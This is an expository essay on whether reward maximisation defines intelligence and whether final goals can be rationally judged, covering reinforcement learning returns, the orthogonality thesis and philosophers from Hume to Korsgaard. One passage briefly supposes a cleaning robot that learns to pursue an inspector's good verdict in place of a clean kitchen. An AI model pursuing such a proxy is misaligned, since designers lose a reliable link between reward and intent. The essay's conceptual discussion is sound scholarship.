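# Whether reward maximisation defines intelligence, and whether the sanity of goals can be assessed

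## The claims at issue and the terms they use

Many researchers in artificial intelligence define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, gives that definition a mathematical form, and some of the field's leading figures hold that maximising reward is enough to produce every ability people associate with intelligence. Critics answer that this definition covers how well a system pursues its goals but leaves out how it judges and chooses them, so a system could rank as highly intelligent while pursuing something mad. The dispute is also part of a much older philosophical debate about whether a person's ultimate desires can be rational or irrational.

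*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a machine that collects round pebbles to illustrate how many skills a trivial reward can call for. The machine finds pebble beaches, works out how tides affect them, persuades people to help, quarries stone and shapes new pebbles from it, and eventually runs a corporation, all to get more pebbles. It seems odd to call this machine stupid, and just as odd to call its goal sane. Whether these reactions conflict depends on what "intelligent" and "sane" mean, and people use both words in several ways without always noticing.

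### Agents, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent and an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment receives that action and returns the next observation. Silver and colleagues use "agent" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, to mean only the part that makes decisions. The pebble collector's arms, cameras and battery are therefore part of the environment, along with the beach and the people it hires. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed.

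A reward is a single number that arrives at each step and measures progress towards the goal at that moment. Here it could be one point per pebble. In the standard formal model, the environment sends the reward and the agent has no say in it. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey, presents this model but also includes a diagram in which the agent computes the reward by comparing its state with an internal goal. The choice makes little difference to the mathematics, but in neither version does the agent decide what the goal should be, which is the gap the critics have in mind.

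What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of its rewards over time. Usually later rewards count for less, which is called discounting. With a discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the return from step $t$ onwards is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose the collector can take either a chipped pebble worth 0.5 at its feet or a perfect one worth 1 two steps away, but not both. Walking to the perfect pebble brings rewards of 0, 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is $0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 1 = 0.81$. Taking the chipped pebble returns only 0.5, so the collector should walk. With $\gamma = 0.7$, walking returns only 0.49, so the collector should take the chipped pebble. The discount factor is therefore part of the agent's goal, since two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors can want different things.

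When outcomes depend on chance, the expected return is the average of the possible returns, weighted by their probabilities. If the tide carries off the perfect pebble half the time, the walk has an expected return of 0.405, and the chipped pebble is again the better choice, even with $\gamma$ still at 0.9.

Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends (at $\gamma = 0.9$, one point per step forever adds up to 10), and it generally pushes the agent to reach its goal sooner. More intuitively, $1 - \gamma$ can be read as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ acts as if each step had a one-in-ten chance of being its last, and an agent with $\gamma = 0$ considers only the present reward. Tasks with a known last step don't need discounting. In Go, for example, the program AlphaZero received 0 until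 the final move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

### Final and instrumental goals

The collector wants lorries, money and the goodwill of its neighbours only because they bring in pebbles. These are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. Pebbles are its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines far cleverer than people, says Bostrom never seems to define "final goal" in the book, and gives the natural reading, a goal that everything else the agent does is there to serve. A rough way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask whether the agent would still pursue a goal that no longer helped it get anything else. If pebbles began to fall from the sky into its store, the collector would have no more use for its corporation. Human goals are harder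 to sort, since a person may want to be healthy both for its own sake and in order to keep working.

Criticising an instrumental goal is fairly easy. If the collector opens a quarry in rock that crumbles to dust, it has made a mistake by its own standard, and anyone who knows geology can point that out. A final goal is harder to criticise because it serves no further goal, so it is hard to see at first what kind of mistake it could be. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses the same distinction in its orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was.

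Much of the literature moves between reward and final goal without distinguishing them. A reward is a number that designers or a training process push the agent to accumulate. A final goal is whatever the agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a designer who wants a clean kitchen might reward a robot for cleanliness, as judged by a person who looks in now and then. After training, the robot might pursue a clean kitchen, a good verdict from the inspector, or something else that coincided with both during training. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) draws a related distinction between goals that the agent itself holds and goals that a designer holds on its behalf. The pebble collector is a simple case because its reward, its final goal and its designer's goal are stipulated to be the same.

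### Four claims that people run together

The definition claim is about what the word "intelligence" means, so one can reject it without disagreeing about any fact concerning any machine. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), an article for lay readers by one of the founders of the field, defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" presumably excludes physical strength and wealth. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, requires success across a wide range of environments, so a program that plays superb chess and does nothing else would not score as highly intelligent.

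The expression claim, which is about notation, is that every goal can be written as a reward. Its standard form is the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, which holds that whatever people mean by "goals and purposes" can sensibly be treated as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. The strength of the claim depends on what counts as a goal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the goal is just to follow one fixed rule, with one right action for each situation, the claim is trivially true, because the reward can be +1 for the right action and −1 for any other. The claim is much stronger if a goal has to rank every possible course of events against every other.

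The sufficiency claim is about where abilities come from. Silver and colleagues' reward-is-enough hypothesis holds that an agent's intelligence, along with the abilities that go with it, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". They reason that in a world as complicated as ours, even collecting pebbles requires perception, planning, language and some understanding of other people. In a footnote, they warn against confusing this with Sutton's hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can represent all goals, whereas theirs is about the abilities that arise in pursuing any one such goal.

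The last claim, the method claim, is advice to engineers. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning predominantly from experience, meaning data that an agent generates by acting and seeing what happens, rather than mostly from text and judgements produced by people. Silver and colleagues had already separated the question of how to build an agent from their main hypothesis, which they describe as agnostic on it. They compare the ambiguity in "reinforcement learning" to the one in "mountain climbing", which can mean the problem of getting up the mountain or the ropes and pitons people use to do it.

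It is easy to see why the four claims often appear together. Bowling and colleagues note that the definition claim and the expression claim jointly imply that solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. If intelligence is achieving goals, and every goal is a reward to maximise, then a system that can maximise any reward has all the intelligence there is. The sufficiency claim sounds similar, but it says that a system pursuing one reward, perhaps a silly one, would acquire general abilities along the way. The definition and expression claims do not guarantee this, because what they imply concerns a system that could maximise any reward it was given.

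In fact any one of the four could be wrong while the other three stood.

Even if the definition is wrong, rewards might still be able to express every goal, and adaptive systems might still come about by pursuing rewards through trial and error. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) lists rival accounts, including one that defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. On that account, a system that reached its goals by using a vast stock of ready-made answers would not be very intelligent, whatever its score.

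Some goals may be impossible to write as a reward. One candidate is a goal that depends on the past, such as keeping a promise made last year, if the reward has to be a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. (A designer can often get round this by including the promise in the state.) Such a case would not affect the argument about the pebble collector. Its reward is easy to write down, and if collecting pebbles is enough to produce general intelligence, that remains true even if keeping a promise cannot be written as a reward.

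The sufficiency claim could fail on its own if maximising a single reward tended to produce narrow specialists. For example, a collector that found an inexhaustible beach might stay there and perfect a scooping motion. Builders would then need many rewards, or other training signals alongside reward, though learning from experience could still be the best method for all of them. The method claim could fail on its own if reward maximisation explained intelligence but trial and error was too slow or too dangerous a way to produce it. Engineers would then do better to use records of what people have done.

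### Three tests of a sane goal

"Sane" also has several meanings, each with its own test. A critic who calls the collector's goal mad might mean that the collector's preferences contradict one another, that it would drop the goal if it thought harder, or that pebbles are not worth so much effort.

The coherence test checks whether an agent's preferences are consistent. Its usual form comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose four conditions Bowling and colleagues restate. Completeness requires the agent to rank any two prospects, though it may rank them equally. Transitivity rules out circular preferences, so an agent that prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate must not prefer chocolate to an apple. Independence requires that mixing the same third outcome into both options does not change which one the agent prefers. If it prefers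 an apple to a banana, it must also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a flip with the same odds that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Continuity requires that, for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

The collector passes if it ranks every prospect by the expected number of pebbles. Any two numbers can be compared, and if one number is larger than a second, and the second is larger than a third, the first is larger than the third. The collector prefers five pebbles to four, so it also prefers a coin toss for five or nothing to a coin toss for four or nothing. It ranks a 40 per cent chance of ten, and otherwise none, equal to four for certain. The same reasoning would apply if it counted lives saved instead of pebbles, and it applies to any agent that ranks prospects by expected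 return. Writing a goal as a reward is therefore enough to make it coherent in this sense.

A goal passes the reflection test if the agent would keep it after getting full information and thinking carefully. Goals that rest on ignorance or haste fail. For example, someone with perfectly orderly preferences may want above all to be a surgeon, then lose that wish after a week of watching what surgeons do. The result depends on the agent as well as the goal, since another person might watch the same week of work and want to be a surgeon more than ever.

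It is less clear whether the pebble collector would pass the test. If careful thought, for this machine, means asking what leads to more pebbles, it will pass trivially. Giving up collecting would leave it with fewer pebbles, so it will always endorse its goal. If careful thought includes being open to considerations unrelated to pebbles, the answer depends on whether the machine has that capacity and where the capacity came from.

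The content test is whether a goal is worth pursuing, whatever the agent thinks of it. The collector fails by any standard that people ordinarily use. A heap of round stones that nobody looks at or builds with does not justify a quarry, let alone a corporation and a lifetime of work. Maximising pebbles is therefore coherent but not worth doing, and checking the goal for contradictions would never show that it is not worth doing. The test needs a standard from outside the agent, and some philosophers deny that there is one. On their view, the collector's goal is merely different from ours, and the content test cannot determine whether it is worth pursuing.

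Conversely, a donor who wants to relieve suffering might, when choosing between two charities at a time, prefer the malaria charity to the famine charity, the famine charity to the eye hospital, and the eye hospital to the malaria charity. These circular preferences fail the coherence test, but few people would say anything was wrong with the donor's goal.

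## Whether reason can judge a final goal: philosophers from Hume to Nozick, 1739–1993

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume tried to prove that reason alone can neither move anyone to act nor oppose a desire. Most people who have since asked if a final goal can be irrational have started from that section, including the many who think he was wrong.

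Hume holds that reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or works out from experience what causes what, and that neither kind motivates anyone by itself. A merchant adds up what he owes because he wants to pay the debt. Knowing that one thing causes another doesn't motivate someone who is indifferent to both. He infers that reason cannot hold back a passion (his word for a desire or emotion) either, since only a contrary impulse could do that and reason cannot produce one. Hume thinks that when people feel torn between reason and passion, they are mistaking a calm passion, such as kindness to children or the love of life, for reason.

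Hume then argues that a passion cannot be false. A belief is a sort of copy of the world and is false when it does not match the world, but a passion is not a copy of anything. His anger no more refers to something else than does his being thirsty, or sick, or "more than five foot high". If falsity is the only fault that reasoning can find, reasoning can find no fault in a passion.

Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable in two loose senses. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as when a child fears a monster under the bed, or it may lead someone to choose means that will not work. Even then, he blames the judgement rather than the passion, and he expects the passion to go once the judgement changes. In his example, he longs for a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, and stops longing for it when someone convinces him that it does not.

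In his most famous example, Hume says that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not acting contrary to reason, provided he has no false beliefs. Hume adds two cases that people quote less often. It would not be contrary to reason for him to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest discomfort, or to prefer what he himself admits is the lesser good for him. The point is not especially about selfishness, since the second choice is absurdly generous and the third merely imprudent. Hume doesn't recommend any of these choices. Elsewhere in the *Treatise* he traces moral judgement to feeling, so he can still find the man with the finger monstrous, though he can't accuse him of bad reasoning.

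The claim that a passion refers to nothing is hard to believe, since people are angry at somebody about something, and thirst is thirst for a drink. A defender of Hume can give up that claim and keep most of the argument by using an example from *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the detective's list is wrong. But if the shopper's list says butter and he comes home with margarine, nobody corrects the list. A desire is like the shopper's list in that it is about something but isn't false when the world fails to match it. This repairs Hume's claim that desires cannot be false, but they might still be faulty in other ways, and most of his critics have looked for such a fault.

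### Coherence and the money pump

Modern Humeans usually let a person have any final goals, however perverse, as long as her preferences are coherent. Hume did not require coherence, and he offers no grounds for requiring it. On his account, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has three passions, none of which need involve a false belief. The coherence requirement therefore needs a separate defence, and the usual one is the money-pump argument.

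Suppose Ann owns painting A and has these circular preferences, each strong enough that she would pay £1 to make the swap. A dealer offers her C in exchange for A and £1. She prefers C to A, so she accepts. He then offers B for C and £1, and then A for B and £1, and she accepts both times. Ann now has the painting she started with and £3 less, and the dealer can begin again. She agreed to each trade because she preferred the painting she would get, but together the trades left her worse off by her own standards.

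*Rational choice*, which tries to define rationality by consistency alone, generalises the complaint. Any outcome that a person's choices can lead her to through a series of decisions must be one she would have chosen directly from all the outcomes the series could have led to. Ann would never choose "A, and £3 poorer" if she could also have A for nothing. The paper concludes that one could talk anyone irrational in this sense out of her own preferences, and that its definition puts "weak but non-vacuous constraints" on choices between ends.

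The simple pump fails against someone who looks ahead. Suppose Ann knows that the dealer will make his three offers in order and leave as soon as she refuses one. She can see that if she accepts B in the second trade, she will then swap it for A. She prefers C, which she would already hold, to A, so she would refuse the second trade. She would have paid £1 for a painting she prefers to A, and the dealer would get no more money from her. Philosophers have since designed more elaborate pumps that also work on people with foresight, though these need stronger assumptions about how such people plan.

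The coherence test also depends on what counts as the same option. Bob prefers staying at home to visiting a gallery, and the gallery to swimming in a freezing lake. But when the choice is between the lake and staying at home, he picks the lake because he thinks staying in would be cowardly. His preferences look circular. He can reply that "staying in when I could have swum" is a different option from "staying in when I could have gone to the gallery", and most people would accept that. But if any difference can count, Ann can give a similar defence of her choices about paintings, and nobody's choices will fail the test. John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that coherence can rule something out only if there is a limit on which differences it is rational to care about. Such a limit is already a judgement about what people want, so the coherence test is less neutral about the content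 of preferences than it looks.

Even if the test works as its defenders intend, Hume's man can pass it. Suppose he values each outcome by the money he has left, minus £1 million if his finger is scratched, and gives no weight to the end of the world. Assume too that he and his money would survive it. He can choose a 2 per cent chance of a scratch with the world safe, or a 1 per cent chance with the world certain to end. He values the expected cost of the first at £20,000 and the second at £10,000, so he ends the world, and would pay up to £10,000 to do so. No dealer can money-pump him, because he accepts a trade only when it raises his expected total, and a series of such trades cannot return him to his starting position with less money.

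### Whether a want needs a point

Anscombe doubts that people can want just anything. In *Intention* she imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud and, when asked what for, replies that he just wants it. A listener who took him seriously would look for the point. Perhaps the mud is a symbol of something, or he finds it delightful, or he would like to have something to call his own. If every suggestion fails, Anscombe thinks it is no longer clear that he wants the mud at all.

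E. J. Bond, in *On Desiring the Desirable*, examines what she requires. The person must see the thing he wants "under the aspect of some good", and that good must be a real form of good, although he may be wrong in thinking that the thing has it. A man who wants a saucer of mud to cure his rheumatism therefore wants it intelligibly, because health is a real good even though mud won't restore it.

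Anscombe's condition excludes less than it first seems to. She discusses the line "Evil be thou my good", spoken by Milton's Satan, and finds a point in it, since Satan keeps his liberty by refusing to submit. If Satan's goal is intelligible, so are the goals of many monstrous people. Hume's man also meets the condition, because wanting to avoid pain is easy to understand. He lacks any sense of proportion, but the condition doesn't exclude him for that, because it applies to each want separately.

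A Humean might also object that some wants are real but have no point. Someone walking along a pavement can feel a strong pull to avoid the cracks without seeing any good in it. Anscombe can answer that this is an urge, whereas she is concerned with the kind of wanting that gives people reasons for what they do. That seems a fair answer, but it weakens the conclusion, because the man with the saucer may then really want his mud even though he has nothing to say in its favour.

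### Reasoning about ends

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor, he said, does not deliberate about whether to heal. The Hungarian-born philosopher Aurel Kolnai disagreed in "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962). A doctor choosing between two treatments has to consider whether one hurts more, costs more or would leave the patient unable to play the violin. If health were her only concern, and the treatments differed only in how well they worked, she would have a technical problem and nothing to deliberate about. Once the pain and the violin matter too, she is weighing ends against one another, and Kolnai thinks deliberation mostly consists of this. Someone choosing between a career and looking after a parent is even more plainly weighing ends.

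Hume's followers can redescribe all this as a contest between passions in which the strongest wins. The person deliberating feels that she is trying to find out which of two things matters more and could get it wrong, but that feeling is weak evidence against them, since Hume has already said that people mistake calm passions for reason. Kolnai's stronger argument is that means and ends can't be separated clearly enough for reason to judge one and not the other. Anyone who criticises a means because of what else it would destroy is already relying on a view about which ends matter.

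Kolnai leaves open how people can compare ends that share no common scale. Scholars of Aristotle supplied part of an answer, and many of them doubt that he meant the remark about means to be as unqualified as it sounds. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, David Wiggins (1980) starts from Aristotle's observation that people's choices reveal their characters better than their actions do. He argues that this makes sense only if choosing involves some specification of what human life is for. A self-indulgent man's choices reveal his character because they show his misconceptions about that end.

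The American philosopher Henry Richardson built a general account of this kind in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). He argues that people's final ends are mostly vague, and that people reason about them by making them more specific. For example, a cellist is devoted to her music and also wants to be a good daughter. Her father, who lives in another city, falls ill. She might decide that being a good daughter means visiting him every weekend, which would end her career, or that it means making sure he is never alone and frightened, which she, her brother and a nurse can manage together. If she chooses the second, she has worked out what one of her ends amounts to, and she prefers this version because it fits better with the rest of what she cares about. This is different from trading off music against duty, and from finding a means to an end, since her end was until then too indefinite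 to have any particular means.

Richardson requires the specific end to be a genuine case of the vague one and to fit her other convictions, including those about what children owe their parents. By those standards, she could not decide that sending a card at Christmas is enough to make her a good daughter. But a woman whose convictions were callous throughout could decide this without contradicting any of them.

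*Rational Deliberation of Ends*, another defence of specification by fit, extends the method to ultimate ends. It argues that Aristotle reaches his account of the ultimate end by fitting many beliefs together, and that people can deliberate about ultimate ends in the same way whether or not they share Aristotle's. The later part develops the theory from Kant's idea of obligatory ends, which for Kant were one's own perfection and the happiness of others. If some ends are obligatory, the callous woman can be judged by a standard outside her own convictions, but that standard depends on Kant's reasons for calling those ends obligatory.

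Kolnai and Richardson both describe people who have many ends, several of them vague. Nearly everybody is like this, so their accounts are a good reply to anyone who thinks that ordinary reasoning is only about means. They are much less useful for criticising someone with a single, perfectly precise final goal, such as owning as many saucers of mud as possible, because he has no second end to weigh against it and nothing left to specify. One can call such a person hardly recognisable as human, but that is a different criticism from saying that he has reasoned badly.

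### Pain on future Tuesdays

The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, distinguishes three versions of the view that what people have most reason to do depends on their present desires. In the instrumental version, people have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil those desires, whatever they are, and Parfit observes that "it could be rational to do anything". In the deliberative version, their reasons depend on what they would want if they knew the facts and were thinking clearly. Parfit defends the critical version, in which some desires are irrational however clearly a person thinks. Other desires may be rationally required, so that people have a reason to do what would fulfil them even if they lack those desires.

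Parfit rejects the old doctrine that rational people look after themselves. He imagines choosing a painful death to save several other people, knowing that this is worse for him. He argues that the desire behind this choice is no less rational than ordinary self-interest. He thinks the same about a composer's desire to write a masterpiece, but he is more doubtful about the desire to stay down a cave longer than anyone else.

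Parfit's best-known example of an irrational desire is a man with Future Tuesday Indifference, who cares about his future pains and pleasures as other people do, except that he never cares about any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much, that he will be the one feeling it, and that "Tuesday" is only a name in a calendar. Hume's exceptions do not apply, because the man has no false beliefs and is choosing effective means. Parfit concludes that the preference itself is irrational, because the day on which a pain falls is no reason to care less about it.

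The case is meant to cast doubt on the more familiar habit of postponing an ordeal despite knowing that waiting will make it worse. In an interview, Parfit (1995) compared the imaginary man with people who do this. He said that they have a reason not to postpone the ordeal, because it will be worse, and that its being further off is no reason to postpone it, since distance in time won't make the pain any less painful or any less theirs. He later separated what people have reason to do from what it is rational for them to do. Parfit (2001) holds that facts provide reasons, while the rationality of a desire depends on the person's beliefs. Someone who drinks poison thinking it is medicine has every reason not to drink it, but may be perfectly rational. The imaginary man's attitude can't be excused in this way, because he knows all the relevant facts.

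Sharon Street, an American philosopher who holds that what matters to a person depends on that person's own evaluative outlook, replied in the paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She suspects that Parfit's man seems irrational mainly because Parfit describes him in so little detail. The philosopher Richard Chappell's blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out the two ways she fills in the description.

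In one, the man's attitude changes at midnight, when Tuesday is no longer in the future. On Monday he might pay £10 to replace a mild operation on Wednesday with an agonising one on Tuesday. Early on Tuesday, now caring about the day in the usual way, he would pay £10 to change it back, and would be £20 poorer with his original appointment. This resembles Ann's money pump, except that the man's preferences at any one moment may be consistent. Street compares his situation to a war between successive selves, almost as if a different person took over the body each Tuesday. His fault might then be that he treats somebody else badly on Mondays.

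In the other, the man, whom Street calls Indy, stays indifferent throughout Tuesday itself. She imagines that some odd evolutionary history has given him a weekly period of detachment, like that of a Buddhist monk who can distance himself from the pain of hot coals. He feels pain on Tuesdays but doesn't mind it, so on Monday he has a fairly good reason to book the operation for Tuesday. He is very strange, but he no longer seems irrational once we know the whole story.

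Chappell answers that Street has changed the example. If Tuesday pain does not trouble Indy as other pain does, he is responding to a difference in what the pain is like, and he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding. To isolate the day itself, Chappell offers Indy a choice between two sessions on a machine that produces experiences. The Tuesday session would give him the full experience of intense suffering, including minding it, if necessary by convincing him that it was Wednesday. The Wednesday session would give him only moderate suffering. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

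This shows that Street's sympathetic portrait depends on Indy's not really suffering, but it doesn't refute her wider view. She could accept that someone who chose the Tuesday session would be consistent and would keep choosing it after any amount of reflection, yet deny that he was making a mistake. Chappell's last step, like Parfit's, appeals to how irrational the choice seems. Most people share that intuition, but neither the Tuesday example nor the machine example can settle the dispute over whether the awfulness of agony gives a person a reason to avoid it even if he doesn't care.

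### Nozick's conditions on preferences

Robert Nozick tried to go beyond Hume with fewer assumptions. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he treats choosing effective means as the part of rationality that everyone accepts, and proposes 23 further conditions on rational preferences, beginning with the standard axioms of decision theory.

Several of the others concern what people want to want. If someone prefers one thing to another, she should also prefer having that preference to lacking it. *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive*, by the psychologist Keith Stanovich, uses Nozick's term "rational integration" for such agreement between first-order and second-order preferences. *Stanovich on CEV* (short for "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they thought better) reproduces a longer passage by Stanovich about John, who prefers to smoke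 but would prefer to prefer not to. This conflict can unsettle his everyday choices so much that he violates the axioms more often than a creature without second-order preferences would. Stanovich says this is one reason humans can be less rational than bees, in the decision theorist's sense.

John could integrate his preferences by giving up either cigarettes or his disapproval of them. Asking what he thinks about the conflict may help, but this third opinion could also go either way, and Stanovich doubts that the highest level reached has any special authority. He borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors repairing a boat at sea, who replace some planks while standing on others that may themselves be rotten. Nozick's condition can therefore show that something is wrong with John's preferences without showing which one is at fault.

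Other conditions come closer to the content of people's goals. A rational person does not desire what she knows is impossible. Other things being equal, she wants whatever she needs to choose rationally, including being alive, so preferring to be dead for no reason is irrational. If she prefers one thing to another, she should have a reason for the preference, have a reason for wanting to have that preference, or be willing to reverse it for some small gain. Someone who prefers red cups to blue for no reason would be rational to switch for a few pence, but irrational to give up her house to keep the preference.

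That last condition seems to make the man with the Tuesday preference irrational, since he would accept agony for a preference he can give no reason for. But he could say his reason is that it will be Tuesday. To reject this, Nozick needs a way to tell good reasons from bad ones, and the verdict then depends mostly on that standard. Hume's man has a stronger case, because the pain of a scratch is an uncontroversial reason to avoid it. The destruction of the world would presumably also end his ability to make choices, which counts against his preference on Nozick's conditions, but only other things being equal, and he thinks the scratch makes them unequal. Nozick goes further than Hume, but not far enough to call this man irrational.

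### Whether means can have authority without ends

Even the most permissive of these views usually assumes that people ought to take the means to their ends. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Christine Korsgaard (1997) argues that a follower of Hume cannot explain why they should.

Suppose that a man's end is whatever he wants most, and that his behaviour shows what that is. If he has toothache and stays away from the dentist, he must have wanted to avoid the drill more than he wanted healthy teeth, and staying at home was an excellent means to that. Korsgaard objects that on this view he cannot fail to pursue his strongest end, and a rule that nobody can break cannot guide anyone. *Rational choice* is open to this objection because it defines preferring A to B as being disposed to take A when B is the only alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preferences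 as comparative evaluations, so a man can rank healthy teeth higher and still not go to the dentist.

Korsgaard thinks we can say he has failed only if we also say that health is still his end while he hides from the dentist, and that it has some claim on him despite his reluctance. She concludes that people can be required to take the means to their ends only if some ends are themselves required. Rationalists who simply declare it true that people ought to take the means do no better in her view, because they cannot explain how knowing this truth would motivate anyone. Her own Kantian answer is that the authority of both means and ends comes from the agent's autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself by one's own principles.

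If she is right, the view that reason governs means but not ends is unstable. It has to allow reason more authority than Hume did or less than his modern followers want. One common response is to read the rule as forbidding people to keep an end while refusing the means they know to be necessary. A man who knows he needs arsenic to poison his aunt must then either buy it or stop intending to poison her, and he can meet the requirement by giving up the intention. On this reading, the rule can hold without any end being good or required.

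R. Jay Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, agrees with Korsgaard that people have a capacity for choice beyond having desires, but he finds her account of it too ambitious because it treats choosing an end as endorsing it. A man who believes his affair is wrong can still show or lack what Wallace calls cleverness in arranging it. If he books the hotel for the wrong night, he has made a planning mistake even though he never endorsed the plan. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a defence of Kant's own account of means and ends, likewise argues that instrumental norms can exist without moral ones. It separates the factual question of what would achieve an end from the question of what a person should do about it.

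These replies leave Korsgaard's criticism of Hume largely intact, because they assume that intending or choosing involves more than having a strongest passion. Her positive conclusion is less secure. The man with toothache may need to regard his health as having a claim on him, but he could have given it that claim himself by deciding to look after his teeth, so it doesn't follow that there are ends everybody must have.

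### Which tests each philosopher accepts

None of these philosophers used exactly the scheme of coherence, reflection and content tests, so sorting them by it takes some judgement. Hume is the most permissive, and would accept only the part of the reflection test that corrects false beliefs. Anscombe's condition is a weak form of the content test, since a goal can meet it and still be dreadful, although she meant it to mark the limits of what can count as wanting. Korsgaard accepts a content test whose standard comes from the agent's own will, so unlike Kolnai and Parfit, she doesn't need values that exist independently of anyone's choices.

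| Philosopher | Coherence | Reflection | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | No | Only to correct false beliefs | No |
| Anscombe | Not her subject | Not her subject | Weakly: a want needs an intelligible point |
| Kolnai | Not his subject | Yes, by weighing ends against each other | Yes |
| Parfit | Not enough | Not enough | Yes |
| Street | Yes | Yes, by the person's own standards | No |
| Nozick | Yes | Yes | Slightly, through a few of his conditions |
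| Korsgaard | Not enough | Yes | Yes, with autonomy as the source |
| Richardson | Yes, as overall fit between ends | Yes | Only through the person's other convictions |

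## Intelligence defined as achieving goals, 1955–2007

Most of the AI researchers who came to define intelligence as achieving goals took no position on whether reason can judge a final goal, but their definitions, much like Hume's view of reason, leave out such judgement. The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007) records that McCarthy coined the name "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a conference at Dartmouth College. At that time, intelligence was still usually judged by comparison with humans.

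McCarthy wanted machines to behave in ways "that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". Marvin Minsky, who organised the conference with him, later described the aim as getting machines to do what would require intelligence "if done by men". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes both as standard formulas. They are easy to apply but can give odd results. A pocket calculator seems to qualify as intelligent, because people use their intelligence to add long columns of figures. A machine that did something no human had attempted might not qualify, because there would be no human performance for comparison.

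Goals entered definitions of intelligence gradually. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two other founders of the field, wrote of behaviour "appropriate to the ends of the system". In his draft *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (1989), McCarthy gives the field's aim as machines that surpass humans at solving problems and achieving goals. His definition in a later article for lay readers, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", no longer mentions humans. But in the same article he answers "Not yet" when asked whether there is a solid definition that does not depend on human intelligence, because nobody can say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent.

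### What the computational part leaves out

McCarthy's definition counts only the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Suppose two people each want to get a piano up to a third-floor flat. One is strong enough to carry it up with a friend. The other isn't, but works out how to rig a pulley from the roof. Both succeed, but only working out the pulley counts towards intelligence. Strength, good eyesight and helpful neighbours all help a person achieve goals, but they don't count because they aren't computation. Excluding them also makes it possible to compare a robot with a program that has no body.

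It is less clear how to treat knowledge. The second person may be clever, or may just have spent ten years moving pianos. In a lecture, Sutton (2023) replaced "computational" with "domain-independent", which would discount know-how that is useful only for pianos. McCarthy cared more about how a program does its computing. He thought chess programs of his day made up for missing "intellectual mechanisms" by examining enormous numbers of positions, and that whenever a program needs far more computation than a person to do equally well, its designers have failed to understand something. He therefore did not treat intelligence as a yes-or-no matter, and would call a program "somewhat intelligent" if it did well using only mechanisms researchers already understood.

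The definition excludes deciding what to aim at because of the word "achieve", not the word "computational", since deciding presumably takes computation too. Someone who chooses a career in order to be rich is exercising an ability to achieve goals, because the choice serves a further goal. Someone who asks whether being rich is worth a lifetime's effort may be thinking just as hard, but the definition doesn't count that thinking as intelligence unless the answer helps with some other goal.

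### When a thermostat has a goal

McCarthy's sentence does not explain what a goal is, or how to tell whether a system has one. Sutton addressed this in a short essay in 2016 and again in a journal commentary in 2020. According to Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton*, his answer comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, whether a system has a goal depends on the stance an observer takes towards it, not on the system alone. An observer should describe a system as having a goal when that is a useful way to understand what it does.

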